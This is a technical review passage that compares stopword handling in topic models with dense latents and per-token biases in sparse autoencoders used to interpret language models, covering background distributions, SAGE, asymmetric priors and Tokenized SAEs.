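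Gibbs sampling tends to put each "the" in whichever topic already dominates its document, so the word mostly reinforces a topic that the content words have made dominant. That may be why stopwords do little damage to most content words, though this is an inference from the Gibbs formula that Schofield and colleagues did not test. It can't be the full explanation, because some common content words did seem to be affected. When Schofield and colleagues deleted stopwords first, one topic had "good", "style", "beautiful" and "dark" among its top words, which look like the vocabulary of reviews. The most similar topic from the models with later deletion had "book", "characters" and "author" instead.

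They advise deleting the most frequent, obvious stopwords before fitting and removing any others afterwards without building a special list. A user can then change that second group without refitting the model, which is useful because it's hard to know in advance which words are dispensable. Dickinson found the same difficulty when classifying US Supreme Court opinions by ideological direction and by whether they rest on constitutional law. He tried three standard stop lists on both tasks, with two settings each. The lists lowered the score in all twelve tests, though the tests overlap a good deal and the losses could be chance. He then removed each of about 18,500 words in turn, refitting the classifier every time, and made lists of the words whose removal had helped. Those lists brought no detectable benefit on new opinions either. When a classifier uses phrases, deleting "and" and "or"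 also merges the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause with its Privileges or Immunities Clause, which are different provisions.

### Why people want to delete dense latents

For some years dense latents had the same reputation as stopwords. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recalls that its researchers often assumed they were noise or background activity. In Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, the interpretability company explains that it kept to an L1 penalty partly because TopK and JumpReLU SAEs seemed to have some very frequent latents. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents tended to have worse automated interpretability scores the more often they were active, at every level of sparsity they tried. (The score measures how well a language model's written explanation of a latent predicts where it is active.)

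Figures from Sun and colleagues imply that an SAE with 16,384 latents for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has a little over 100 dense latents, well under 1% of the dictionary. But each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average token has more than ten active at once. Someone who lists a token's active latents to explain a prediction will keep finding the same unhelpful ones, much like the reader of a topic full of stopwords.

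Some dense latents result from the SAE's settings. Gao and colleagues trained one SAE for GPT-2 small with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, so the average density must be 25%, whatever the activations contain. SAEs with 512 active latents were also worse at matching known features, such as the sentiment or language of a text. With only 768 dimensions to reconstruct, an SAE that uses 512 latents barely needs to be selective. But dense latents also appear in much sparser SAEs, where the settings can't fully explain them.

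### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues asked whether training produces dense latents from any data, or whether something in the activations calls for them. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, each activation vector $x$ becomes

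$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x .$$

A new SAE trained on these vectors learned almost no dense latents. The control was a third SAE, trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents instead, and it still learned plenty of dense latents. The results were the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not get rid of dense latents, since their number leveled off early.

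Removing sparse latents is a good control for the number of dimensions removed. Dense latents mostly come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 sparse latents would usually span close to 100. Dense latents still formed when more dimensions were removed. However, the dense directions probably account for much more of the variation in the activations than an equal number of sparse latents can.

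Dense latents depend on something in the activations, but an individual latent may not have a meaning of its own. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. Any two independent directions in a plane can describe every point in it, and when both are active much of the time, sparsity does little to favor one pair over another. A dense latent that seems uninterpretable may therefore be an arbitrary mixture of two signals that would each make sense alone.

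The experiment also doesn't show whether the sparse latents became clearer, or covered more subjects, without the dense ones, because Sun and colleagues compared only activation densities. Measuring this would be the nearest equivalent of Schofield and colleagues' test, which was the most informative comparison for topic models.

### Opposite pairs

The pairs come from the fact that a latent's activation can't be negative. If the language model uses a direction in both senses, positive and negative, one latent can represent only half of it. The SAE needs another latent that points the opposite way and is active when the first is not. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent $i$,

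$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(e_i, e_j) \times \cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For exact opposites both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would score 1 as well, but Sun and colleagues looked for such duplicates and found none. Most dense latents, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

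A density threshold is therefore a poor way to choose which latents to delete. If the positive half of a pair is active on 12% of tokens and the negative half on 8%, a rule that deletes every latent above 10% would remove only the positive half. The SAE could then represent the signal only when it is negative. Deleting stopwords from a topic model doesn't cause this problem, because no word is the negative of another.

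### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, with an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context binding | which of a text's main ideas is current | steering changes the subject in the right direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
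| Entropy regulation | directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | more than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in those directions |
| Initial letter | next tokens that start with one letter | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share the letter |
| Part of speech | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | the word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
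| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 |

The part-of-speech latents are mostly in early layers. In layer 2, one latent is active on words that carry a lot of meaning, while its opposite is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the", "in" and "a". This pair comes close to being the language model's own stop list, and a researcher who deleted dense latents to remove stopwords would delete it.

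Most of these tests are correlations, but Sun and colleagues also intervened in the model for two of the classes, the first of which was entropy regulation. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. A matrix turns the final activation vector into a score for each token, and some directions have almost no effect on those scores. In the last layer, 40% of the dense latents align with these directions. They look like good candidates for deletion because the passages that activate them are hard to interpret and they promote no sensible tokens.

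These latents can still affect the output, because the model divides the vector by its size before applying the matrix. A large component in one of these hidden directions increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores. If the vector becomes 25% longer, the top token's 4-nat lead over its nearest rival falls to 3.2 nats, and the odds between them drop from about 55 to 1 to about 25 to 1. Sun and colleagues fixed the activations at a constant value along one such pair's direction, and the model's entropy fell. When they also held the divisor at its original value, the effect was much smaller, as this explanation predicts. But other latents of the same class had hardly any effect on entropy, and their purpose is unknown.

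Sun and colleagues tested for context binding using pairs of middle-layer latents that stay active over long stretches of text. In one document, one latent in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the start of a document and let it continue, once without steering and once steered towards each latent. Another language model judged which latent's earlier passages each continuation resembled. When steering changed the verdict, it usually did so in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, it did so in 81.5% of those cases.

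Sun and colleagues then had the judge work from passages in other documents. The share of unclear verdicts rose from between 2% and 5% to between 53% and 80% for the eleven pairs they list. If the latents had a fixed meaning, those passages should have worked nearly as well. The latents seem to work rather like the word "it", which is common everywhere and refers to something different each time. They acknowledge that the pairs might have some fixed but very abstract meaning that the judge couldn't recognise. Either way, the steering results are evidence that the directions affect what the model writes.

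### Latents that are dense in one language

Whether a latent counts as dense depends on the text used to measure it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used text in 15 languages to search about two million SAE latents across all layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They found 540 that were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other.

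When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. English was an exception, perhaps because it makes up so much of the training data that its latents are more specialised. Adding the latents' directions could make the model write in that language, though strong steering often made the text incoherent. Counting each language's active latents identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for this.

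These latents are like domain-specific stopwords. Suppose one is active on 15% of Thai tokens and almost nowhere else. In a corpus that is 2% Thai, its density is only 0.3%, so it isn't dense, and it is worth keeping because it is an excellent clue to a document's language. In a corpus of Thai newspapers, it is active in practically every article, so it doesn't help distinguish them and is worth hiding.

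### The latents nobody has explained

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and most of their interpretive work was on one language model. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. The retraining experiment can't test this, because removing a dense latent's direction from the activations will make the latent disappear whether it represents one real signal or a mixture.

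Anthropic had similar success with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a model's layers instead of reconstructing their input. The researchers suggested plausible meanings for six of the ten densest of its 30 million features, including features for commas, newlines and places where a sentence could end. In a dictionary this large, one would expect training to split a dense feature into many sparser ones if possible, so the researchers took the survival of these ten as a sign that each has a function. The transcoder's dense features did not form opposite pairs, so such pairs seem to be specific to SAEs rather than common to all dense features.

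In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith and colleagues tried a training penalty against dense latents and were unsure afterwards whether removing them was desirable. They suspected that the penalty might just split a puzzling latent into several rarer ones that are equally puzzling. A reader worried that splitting a truly dense subspace could take an SAE further from the language model's own features while improving its interpretability scores. The researchers replied that something like that was quite plausible.

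The unexplained latents justify some caution about the phrase "features, not bugs", but the case for treating them as noise is weaker still. Several classes of dense latents that once seemed meaningless turned out to have a use, and the entropy latents would have seemed meaningless to anyone who only read the passages that activate them.

### Where deletion is safe

Hiding dense latents from a display, like deleting common words after fitting a topic model, does no damage as long as the SAE is unchanged and people can bring the latents back. Removing them is also harmless when latents are used to organise documents. Zheng and colleagues filtered out latents unrelated to subject matter before fitting topics, and *Latent Terms* (2026) uses latents as the vocabulary of a search index, where a latent that is equally active in every document can't help to rank them. But density should be measured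 on the collection being organised, as the share of documents in which a latent is active, not the share of tokens. A latent that is active throughout one document in ten has the same 10% token density as one that is active on every tenth token of every document, but only the first is a useful index term.

Deleting dense latents from the reconstruction is riskier than deleting common words from a topic. When someone deletes a word, the formula above rescales the remaining probabilities so that they still sum to 1. An SAE's remaining latents don't adjust in this way. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of tokens, with an average strength of 5 when active. On average it adds 2 units along its direction, and the decoder bias was fitted with that contribution present. Setting the latent to zero therefore moves the average reconstruction by 2 units, possibly outside the range of activations that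 the language model normally produces. A researcher can correct this shift by adding the latent's average contribution to the bias, but the variation from token to token is still lost, and some of that variation affects the output.

An explanation of how the model reached a prediction therefore has to include the dense latents, even unnamed ones. Someone who traced an uncertain prediction through sparse latents alone might correctly find why the model favoured one token over another, but could miss why it gave that token a probability of 40% instead of 80%, because the direction that sets the model's confidence would be among the deleted latents.

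## Background distributions and per-token biases

A modeller can give common words their own component instead of deleting them, so that the rest of the model doesn't need to represent them. In a topic model, this component is a background distribution over words that all documents share. SAEs have always had a simple background in the decoder bias, and Dooms and Wilhelm extended it to a separate bias for every token. This clearly improves reconstruction, at least in small models, but the evidence that it also produces better latents is much weaker.

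### A topic that every document shares

With a background, each word comes from the shared distribution $q$ with probability $\pi$, and otherwise from one of the document's topics:

$$p(w \mid \theta) = \pi\, q_w + (1-\pi) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, \beta_{k,w}$$

The earlier document has 1,000 words, 60 of which are "the". If $\pi = 0.4$ and the background gives "the" a probability of 0.15, the background alone produces it at the true rate of 0.06. The topics can then give it zero probability without the net loss of about 190 nats that ordinary LDA would incur.

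Fitting the model involves estimating whether each word came from the background or from a topic, and Bayes' rule gives the probability. Suppose 40% of words come from the background and 60% from topics. If the background probability of "people" is 0.02 and the document's topics give it 0.001 on average, the chance that a particular "people" came from a topic is $0.6 \times 0.001$ divided by $0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.001$, or about 7%, so the word has little effect on the topics. If "autism" has a background probability of 0.0005 and the topics give it 0.02, the chance is over 98%, so it has much more effect.

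The formula allows topics without stopwords but doesn't require them. If the background and every topic gave "the" a probability of 0.06, the model would predict the word just as well. The prior on topics probably helps keep stopwords out of them, since a small $\eta$ favours topics that concentrate on few words.

### General, topical and special words

An early model of this kind came from a problem with search engines. Someone who searches for "election campaign Camejo" wants articles on US presidential campaigns that mention Peter Camejo, a vice-presidential candidate in 2004. LDA recognises the subject but loses the name, because Camejo is too rare to matter in any topic. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers (2006), in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, therefore gave each document a private distribution $s_d$ over "special" words, alongside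 the topics and a background:

$$p(w \mid d) = \pi_{d,0} \sum_k \theta_k\, \beta_{k,w} + \pi_{d,1}\, s_{d,w} + \pi_{d,2}\, q_w$$

The three weights add up to one, and each document has its own. Gibbs sampling works much as in LDA, except that a word can also move to the background or to its document's special words. The probability that it moves to the background is proportional to

$$(n_{d,2} + \gamma) \times \frac{n_{w,2} + \eta}{n_2 + V\eta}$$

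where $n_{d,2}$ counts the document's other background words, $n_{w,2}$ counts the other background occurrences of the same word across the corpus, $n_2$ counts all of them, and $\gamma$ is a small prior count.

Chemudugunta and colleagues fitted the model with 200 topics to four collections. In papers from a machine learning conference, the most probable background words were "set", "number" and "results". In patents they included "fig", "claim" and the stem "invent", and in news stories "nation" and the stems of "say" and "president". These are domain-specific stopwords, and the model finds them without a list. It could have helped the user in Wallach's imaginary dialogue, who removed "the" and then got topics full of "invention".

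However, the background lists contain no "the" or "of", which would have been at the top if they had been in the data. Chemudugunta and colleagues excluded stopwords from their example of news articles about Enron, and they must have done much the same here. The background accounted for only 5% to 11% of the remaining words, depending on the collection. Special words accounted for a much larger share in long documents, such as 58% in patents.

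They tested retrieval with queries of three to five rare words from the conference papers. Under LDA, 81% of the ten top-ranked documents contained at least one query word, compared with 97% under both the full model and a version with special words but no background. In two other collections with human relevance judgements, the versions with and without the background again did not differ significantly. The special words therefore explain the gain in retrieval. Nobody measured whether the background made the topics easier to read.

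### Topics as deviations from the background

Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, objected that LDA has to learn the high frequency of "the" and "of" again for every topic, which wastes data. In their model, SAGE, a topic records only how it differs from the background:

$$\beta_{k,w} = \frac{\exp(m_w + \delta_{k,w})}{\sum_v \exp(m_v + \delta_{k,v})}$$

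Here $m_w$ is the fixed log background frequency of word $w$, and $\delta_{k,w}$ is topic $k$'s deviation from it. A prior pushes most deviations to exactly zero. Every word uses both terms, so there is no switch that assigns some words to the background and others to a topic.

SAGE leaves "the" in every topic. If the deviation of "the" is zero, it keeps a probability of about 0.06 in each topic and would still come first in a list sorted by probability. But a reader can sort by deviation instead. If a topic makes "autism" six times as probable as in the background, the deviation of "autism" is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, which puts it far above "the".

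Eisenstein and colleagues kept the stopwords in their first two tests. In one, they classified posts from 20 internet newsgroups, using 50,000 word types. SAGE beat the usual Dirichlet model at every training set size, by more than ten percentage points when data were scarce. In the other, they modeled topics in machine learning papers, using 10,000 word types. SAGE predicted unseen papers better than LDA in all five runs with 25 topics and all five with 50. As the number of topics rose from 10 to 50, the share of non-zero deviations fell from 5% to 1%, so a typical topic went from about 500 distinctive words to about 100.

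Eisenstein and colleagues attribute SAGE's better predictions to rare words, so the result is weaker evidence for modelling stopwords as background than it looks. LDA gave the rarest words very different probabilities in different topics based on a few occurrences, while SAGE mostly left them at their background rates. Eisenstein and colleagues did not count stopwords in the topics of either model.

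In a large corpus, the prior may also fail to keep the deviation for "the" at zero. Suppose a topic covers 200,000 tokens and uses "the" 10% more often than average. It would contain about 13,200 uses instead of 12,000, and a deviation of $\ln 1.1$ would improve the log-probability by about 62 nats, which is probably enough to overcome the prior. The deviation is still small, so "the" would stay low on a list sorted by deviation. *Sparse Additive Text Models with Low Rank Background*, a later extension, makes the related criticism that a single background for all topics may be too strong an assumption, and lets the background vary between topics in a restricted way.

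### The decoder bias as a background

An SAE's decoder bias resembles the background in SAGE, and the latents supply the deviations from it. But SAGE's background has a separate number for every word in the vocabulary, so it can account for "the", "of" and "and" together. The decoder bias adds the same vector at every token, whether "the" or "nanotube", so it can absorb what all tokens have in common but not what is specific to a common token.

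The decoder bias may not absorb all of the direction that activations share. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose decoder directions line up with the decoder bias. One possible reason is that activations contain the shared direction in varying amounts but the bias has a fixed strength, so the SAE needs latents to adjust it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, but only 4% when the first position of each text was excluded. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the figures were 92% and 88%. Two SAEs trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M from different random starts shared only 4% of their top 50 latents. Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training raised the overlap to 86%, and removing 50 directions instead of one gave no further improvement.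 These SAEs were small, with 4,096 latents and a million training tokens. The remedy amounts to a background whose strength varies from vector to vector, since one can measure how much of the direction each vector contains and add it back after reconstruction.

### One bias for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's Tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one learned vector $L_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

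$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} + L_t$$

The encoder still receives the whole activation vector and computes $z$ as before, and the decoder then adds the entry for the current token. With the rest of the SAE fixed, the entry that minimises squared error is the average of what the latents and the shared bias leave unexplained when that token occurs. The table therefore captures what all occurrences of "the" have in common. The latents still have to represent the differences between one "the" and another. Those differences occur on 6% of tokens, so the table reduces the pressure from frequent tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

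The idea follows from the estimate that 35% to 45% of latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly rebuild common single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model on single tokens without context and recorded which latents activated. In layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token alone. For 66% of these, the test correctly predicted at least one token that activates the latent, and for 39% it predicted the top one. They also read through the first 21 latents and judged more than half to be uninteresting reconstructions. Some responded to "in" and "With", but others responded to "Pier", "told", "recipe" and "example", which are not stopwords. A stop list would have missed most of these, whereas the table has an entry for every token.

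The table also works only if token identity makes up a large part of the activations. To check this, they compared activation vectors from 128-token prompts with the vectors that each token in the vocabulary produces on its own. In every layer and model they tried, the prompt's last token or a near-identical variant was the closest match more than 20% of the time. This held even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

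Each entry starts training at half the vector that its token produces on its own. The table needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest of the SAE, because an entry changes only when its token appears. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs with 12,288 latents matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster.

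### Whether the latents improve

The table was meant mainly to free latents for more interesting things, rather than to improve reconstruction. Dooms and Wilhelm rated latents from 1 to 5 on complexity, which ranges from single tokens to deep meaning, and on consistency, which is how reliably a latent follows its pattern. They did not know which SAE each latent came from.

| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Complexity | Consistency |
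|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L1 penalty | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Tokenized, L1 penalty | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary, TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Tokenized, TopK | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Public SAE, not tokenized | 2.5 | 4.1 |

They rated only 20 latents and warn against reading much into the scores. The public SAE, which has no lookup table, scored nearly as well as the best tokenized SAE, so much of the improvement may reflect weak baselines.

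An automatic test agrees with the ratings. Dooms and Wilhelm cut passages down to their last few tokens and checked how many each latent needed before it became strongly active. In the tokenized SAEs, fewer latents needed only one token, and more needed three or more. But a latent that needs three tokens doesn't necessarily track the subject of a passage. Of the first 25 or so latents they describe from a tokenized SAE, only one follows a passage's general theme, movie storylines. Many of the others follow word fragments, pairs such as "shown that", or numbers before "feet" and "metres". Once the table accounts for the most common single tokens, the latents learn the most common short phrases, much as "invention" rose to the top of the patent topics when "the" was gone.

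The tokenized SAEs also had many dead latents, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, which was up to twice as many as in the ordinary SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm had not yet tried the usual remedies for dead latents.

### Whether the extra vectors explain the gain

The table adds 50,257 vectors to an SAE with 12,288 latents, which triples its size. In the comments on Dooms and Wilhelm's longer account, a reader asked whether an ordinary SAE would do as well with that many more latents. Dooms and Wilhelm replied by comparing a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents to an ordinary one with 49,152. Counting the table, the tokenized SAE has about 56,000 vectors, so the two have similar numbers of vectors. The tokenized SAE reconstructed better with 30 active latents.

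This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster than the tokenized one when training stopped after 130 million tokens, and the tokenized SAE had the table entry in addition to its 30 active latents. The reader proposed a stricter test, with 300 million training tokens and 29 active latents for the tokenized SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm called that fair but had not run it. However, the table entry can't explain the 25% saving. If an ordinary SAE needs 40 active latents where a tokenized one needs 30, counting the table entry as one more only reduces the saving to about 22%.

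### Larger models

Dooms and Wilhelm tested only one model besides GPT-2 small: Pythia-1.4B, which is about ten times as large. They measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. With ordinary TopK SAEs it rose by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% in layers 12, 16 and 20, and with tokenized SAEs by 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The per-token table removed 41% of the increase in layer 12 but only 22% in layer 20. That might mean token identity matters less in deeper layers, although they saw no such decline in GPT-2 small. All the Pythia SAEs were undertrained, at 70 million tokens each.

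Nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model, so we don't know whether the method scales. Larger models may have the same problem, though. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the latents ranked as the top candidates for reasoning in models including the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, a few tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of these latents. The latents are not a random sample of a dictionary, but people had some reason to expect them to represent more than single tokens.

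In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They counted a latent as single-token only if one complete word dominated its 20 strongest activations by a clear margin. In the first layer, where such latents should be easiest to find, they made up 1.35% of the dictionary for GPT-2 small, 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.01% for Gemma 2 9B. These percentages aren't comparable with Dooms and Wilhelm's 35% to 45%, because this definition is far stricter. Dictionary size may explain part of the fall from GPT-2 to Gemma, since the Gemma SAEs have 16,384 latents for a vocabulary of around 256,000 tokens, too few for most tokens to have their own. It can't explain the fall between the two Gemma models, which have the same vocabulary and dictionary size.

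A full table also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. For Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors have 3,584 numbers each, it would contain about 918 million numbers, nearly eight times as many as an SAE with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest including only the most common tokens, which cause most of the problems.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) avoids the need for a table of per-token biases by averaging activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training. Averaging mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token. But the resulting latents describe the whole turn, so a researcher who wants to know what the model computed at a particular word still needs a token SAE.

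### What a lookup table can hide

If the language model uses the identity of common tokens, moving that information out of the latents could hide part of the computation. Cho and colleagues tested whether it does by removing single-token latents from the activations and measuring the score the model gave each latent's token as a possible next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the score fell significantly more than when they removed other latents of similar strength. Removing a latent for a function word changed the score noticeably in 38% of cases, compared with 13% for ordinary nouns.

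Some of this effect is expected, because the decoder direction of a single-token latent tends to resemble the token's own embedding, the vector that first represents it in the model. Cho and colleagues therefore compared these latents with others that were equally close to a token embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases. Their measure is rather narrow, since a text rarely has "the" twice in a row. But removing latents in early layers also disturbed many later layers, so the model seems to use this information for more than predicting repeats.

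The decoder adds the lookup table's information back, so the model still has it. Only someone who reads the active latents and ignores the table would miss it. An account of how the model reached a prediction should therefore treat the table entry as one more active latent, one that already has a label. Given the activation vector at the end of a 128-token prompt, the closest table entry identified the last token 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 35% to 77% for the vectors that tokens produce on their own.

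The label can be too specific, though. The entries for variants such as "The" with and without a leading space are very similar, and those for all the number tokens might be similar too. A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's account pointed out that a later latent that seems to respond to the entry for "9" may be responding to numbers in general.

The same reader suggested subtracting the table entry before the encoder as well:

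$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}} - L_t) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Subtracting the table's token directions in the encoder too would simplify its task, because it would have to describe only what the decoder still needs. It would also treat the table like the shared bias, which the encoder already subtracts. But Dooms and Wilhelm had earlier trained SAEs this way, and the results were harder to interpret. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context. Without the token directions, such latents tended not to activate on those words directly, because the encoder had lost information that was part of their meaning. In the published version, the latents' activations can still depend on token identity, even though the latents no longer have to reconstruct it.

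### A background for describing latents

A background can also improve the description of latents that are already fixed. When Girrbach and Akata learn a word distribution $B_k$ for each latent $k$ of their trained SAE, they make the words of each document as probable as possible under

$$p(w \mid D) = \pi\, q_w + (1-\pi)\sum_k \theta_k\, B_{k,w}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the latent's activation on the document divided by the sum of all its activations. This is the mixture formula from the start of the section, with the topic shares already known. Girrbach and Akata set $\pi$ to 0.3. They also weight each word's contribution to the loss by its inverse document frequency, which shrinks as the word appears in more documents. A word in every document has a weight of zero, so it has no influence on the word distributions at all.

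They tried nine values of $\pi$ on five text collections. The table shows some of the results, averaged over models with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 topics. A language model rated how well each topic's top words belong together and tried to pick out a word planted from another topic. Diversity measures how much the top words differ between topics.

| Background weight $\pi$ | Coherence rating (0–100) | Planted word found | Diversity |
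|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.7 | 45.8% | 3.53 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 48.4% | 3.60 |
| 0.3 | 75.4 | 47.4% | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 73.7 | 47.7% | 3.68 |
| 0.7 | 71.9 | 47.2% | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 65.8 | 45.1% | 3.85 |

Girrbach and Akata describe the scores as stable for background weights between 0.2 and 0.5, which is fair, though coherence is already falling at 0.5. A very large weight does harm, probably because the background then accounts for moderately common words that would help identify a topic. There is little sign that the background is necessary, since a weight of 0.1 gave a slightly better coherence rating than their default of 0.3 and only a slightly worse result on planted words.

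The sweep has no setting of zero, so it can't show what happens without a background. Girrbach and Akata had also filtered out stopwords before learning any word distributions, and the inverse document frequency weights had reduced the influence of other common words, so the background had little left to absorb. Testing the background's value would require keeping the stopwords, switching off the weights and comparing a setting of zero with 0.3.

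Even with all three protections, some latents in their image collections still got high-frequency words. Girrbach and Akata suspect that these latents represent visual concepts that are hard to put into words. A background distribution can't supply a better word when no caption word fits a latent well.

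## Priors that make room for frequent topics and latents

Wallach and colleagues changed one of LDA's priors so that a topic can be common in every document and collect the stopwords, without adding a background distribution. The usual sparsity penalties for SAEs have no equivalent of this prior, because they penalize every active latent equally. Most attempts to treat dense latents differently have penalized them more, which is the opposite of what worked for topic models.

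### An unequal prior on topic mixtures

The prior weight of topic $k$ is $\alpha_k = a\,m_k$, where $a$ is the total weight and the $m_k$ add up to one. Each $m_k$ is the average share of topic $k$ in a document before any of its words are known. A symmetric prior sets every $m_k$ to $1/K$, while an asymmetric prior lets them differ. In the Gibbs formula, the factor for the document becomes $n_{d,k} + a\,m_k$.

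Wallach and colleagues fitted 50 topics to their patent abstracts, once with a symmetric prior and once with an asymmetric one. With the symmetric prior, every topic had a weight of 0.080. With the asymmetric prior, the most heavily used topic, whose top words were "the, a, of, to, and, is, in", had a weight of 0.895, and a topic about fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) had a weight of 0.061.

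Suppose ten words of an abstract are in the fullerene topic and none are in the stopword topic yet. Under the symmetric prior, the document factor for the next "the" is 10.08 for the fullerene topic and 0.08 for the stopword topic, a ratio of 126 to 1. Under the asymmetric prior, the ratio is about 11 to 1. The stopword topic is then more likely if "the" is more than about 11 times as probable there as in the fullerene topic, and each "the" that moves to the stopword topic makes the next one more likely to move too.

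Nobody has to choose the weights or say which topic is for stopwords. Wallach and colleagues gave the $m_k$ a symmetric Dirichlet prior of their own, with total weight $a'$, and averaged over their possible values. The document factor is then

$$n_{d,k} + a\,\frac{\hat n_k + a'/K}{\sum_j \hat n_j + a'}$$

where $\hat n_k$ is at least the number of documents that contain topic $k$ and at most the number of words in it. A topic that appears in many documents therefore becomes more probable in all of them. Stopwords are in every document, so a topic that happens to have more than its share of them will tend to gain weight and attract still more.

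### Why unequal word priors did not help

The other prior in LDA, on the topics' word distributions, can also be unequal. Every topic then starts with more imaginary occurrences of some words than of others. Since all topics share this prior, its fitted values follow the word frequencies of the whole corpus, and every topic starts with many imaginary occurrences of "the". Wallach and colleagues object that this makes topics resemble one another, when a topic is useful only if it differs from the rest.

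They tested all four combinations of equal and unequal priors for topic mixtures and words on the patent abstracts, 1,768 *New York Times* articles and 540 newsgroup posts. Only the patents still contained stopwords. They ran each model five times with 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics. Unequal priors for topic mixtures and equal priors for words gave the best results overall. The reverse combination did very badly on the news articles and newsgroup posts. The model with both priors unequal matched the best one on the patents and newsgroup posts but did poorly on the news articles.

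In the fully unequal model, the parameter that controls how far the word prior departs from symmetry was fitted to the data. On the patents, its median was about $e^{30}$, or ten trillion, which makes the word prior practically symmetric.

Unequal topic mixtures helped most on the collection with stopwords, the patent abstracts. With 50 topics, they raised the log-probability per token by 0.29 nats on the patents and by 0.03 on each of the other collections. But this measure includes the probability of the topic assignments as well as the words, and assignments are easier to predict when one topic is common everywhere. On unseen patent abstracts, where the measure included only the words, the gain was 0.05 nats, which makes each word about 5% more probable on average.

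The unequal prior also made the model less sensitive to the number of topics, so adding topics need not duplicate the stopword topic. When Wallach and colleagues increased the number of topics from 25 to 100, 80% of the words in the largest topic stayed within seven topics. The symmetric prior scattered them over many more.

Averaging over the weights took more than four hours for the patents with 25 topics. Optimising them during fitting took under 30 minutes and gave similar results, so optimisation is fast enough for routine use.

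Wallach and colleagues did not ask people to rate the topics, and they give only a handful of examples as evidence that the topics became more readable. Of the five topics they list for the best model, three are clean lists such as "material, particles, coating, inorganic". One is the stopword topic, and the last, "sub, is, c, or, and, n, sup", looks like fragments of chemical formulas. They still recommend a short standard stop list for efficiency, but they stress that users no longer need a corpus-specific list, which might delete common but meaningful words.

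### One topic set aside for stopwords

Fan and colleagues decided in advance which topic would take the stopwords. In their models with 20 topics, one topic has a flat prior, with one imaginary occurrence of every word. In the other 19, each word's prior weight is proportional to its average tf-idf score, which is low for words that appear in most documents. Unequal word priors failed for Wallach and colleagues, but this one differs between topics and gives common words less weight.

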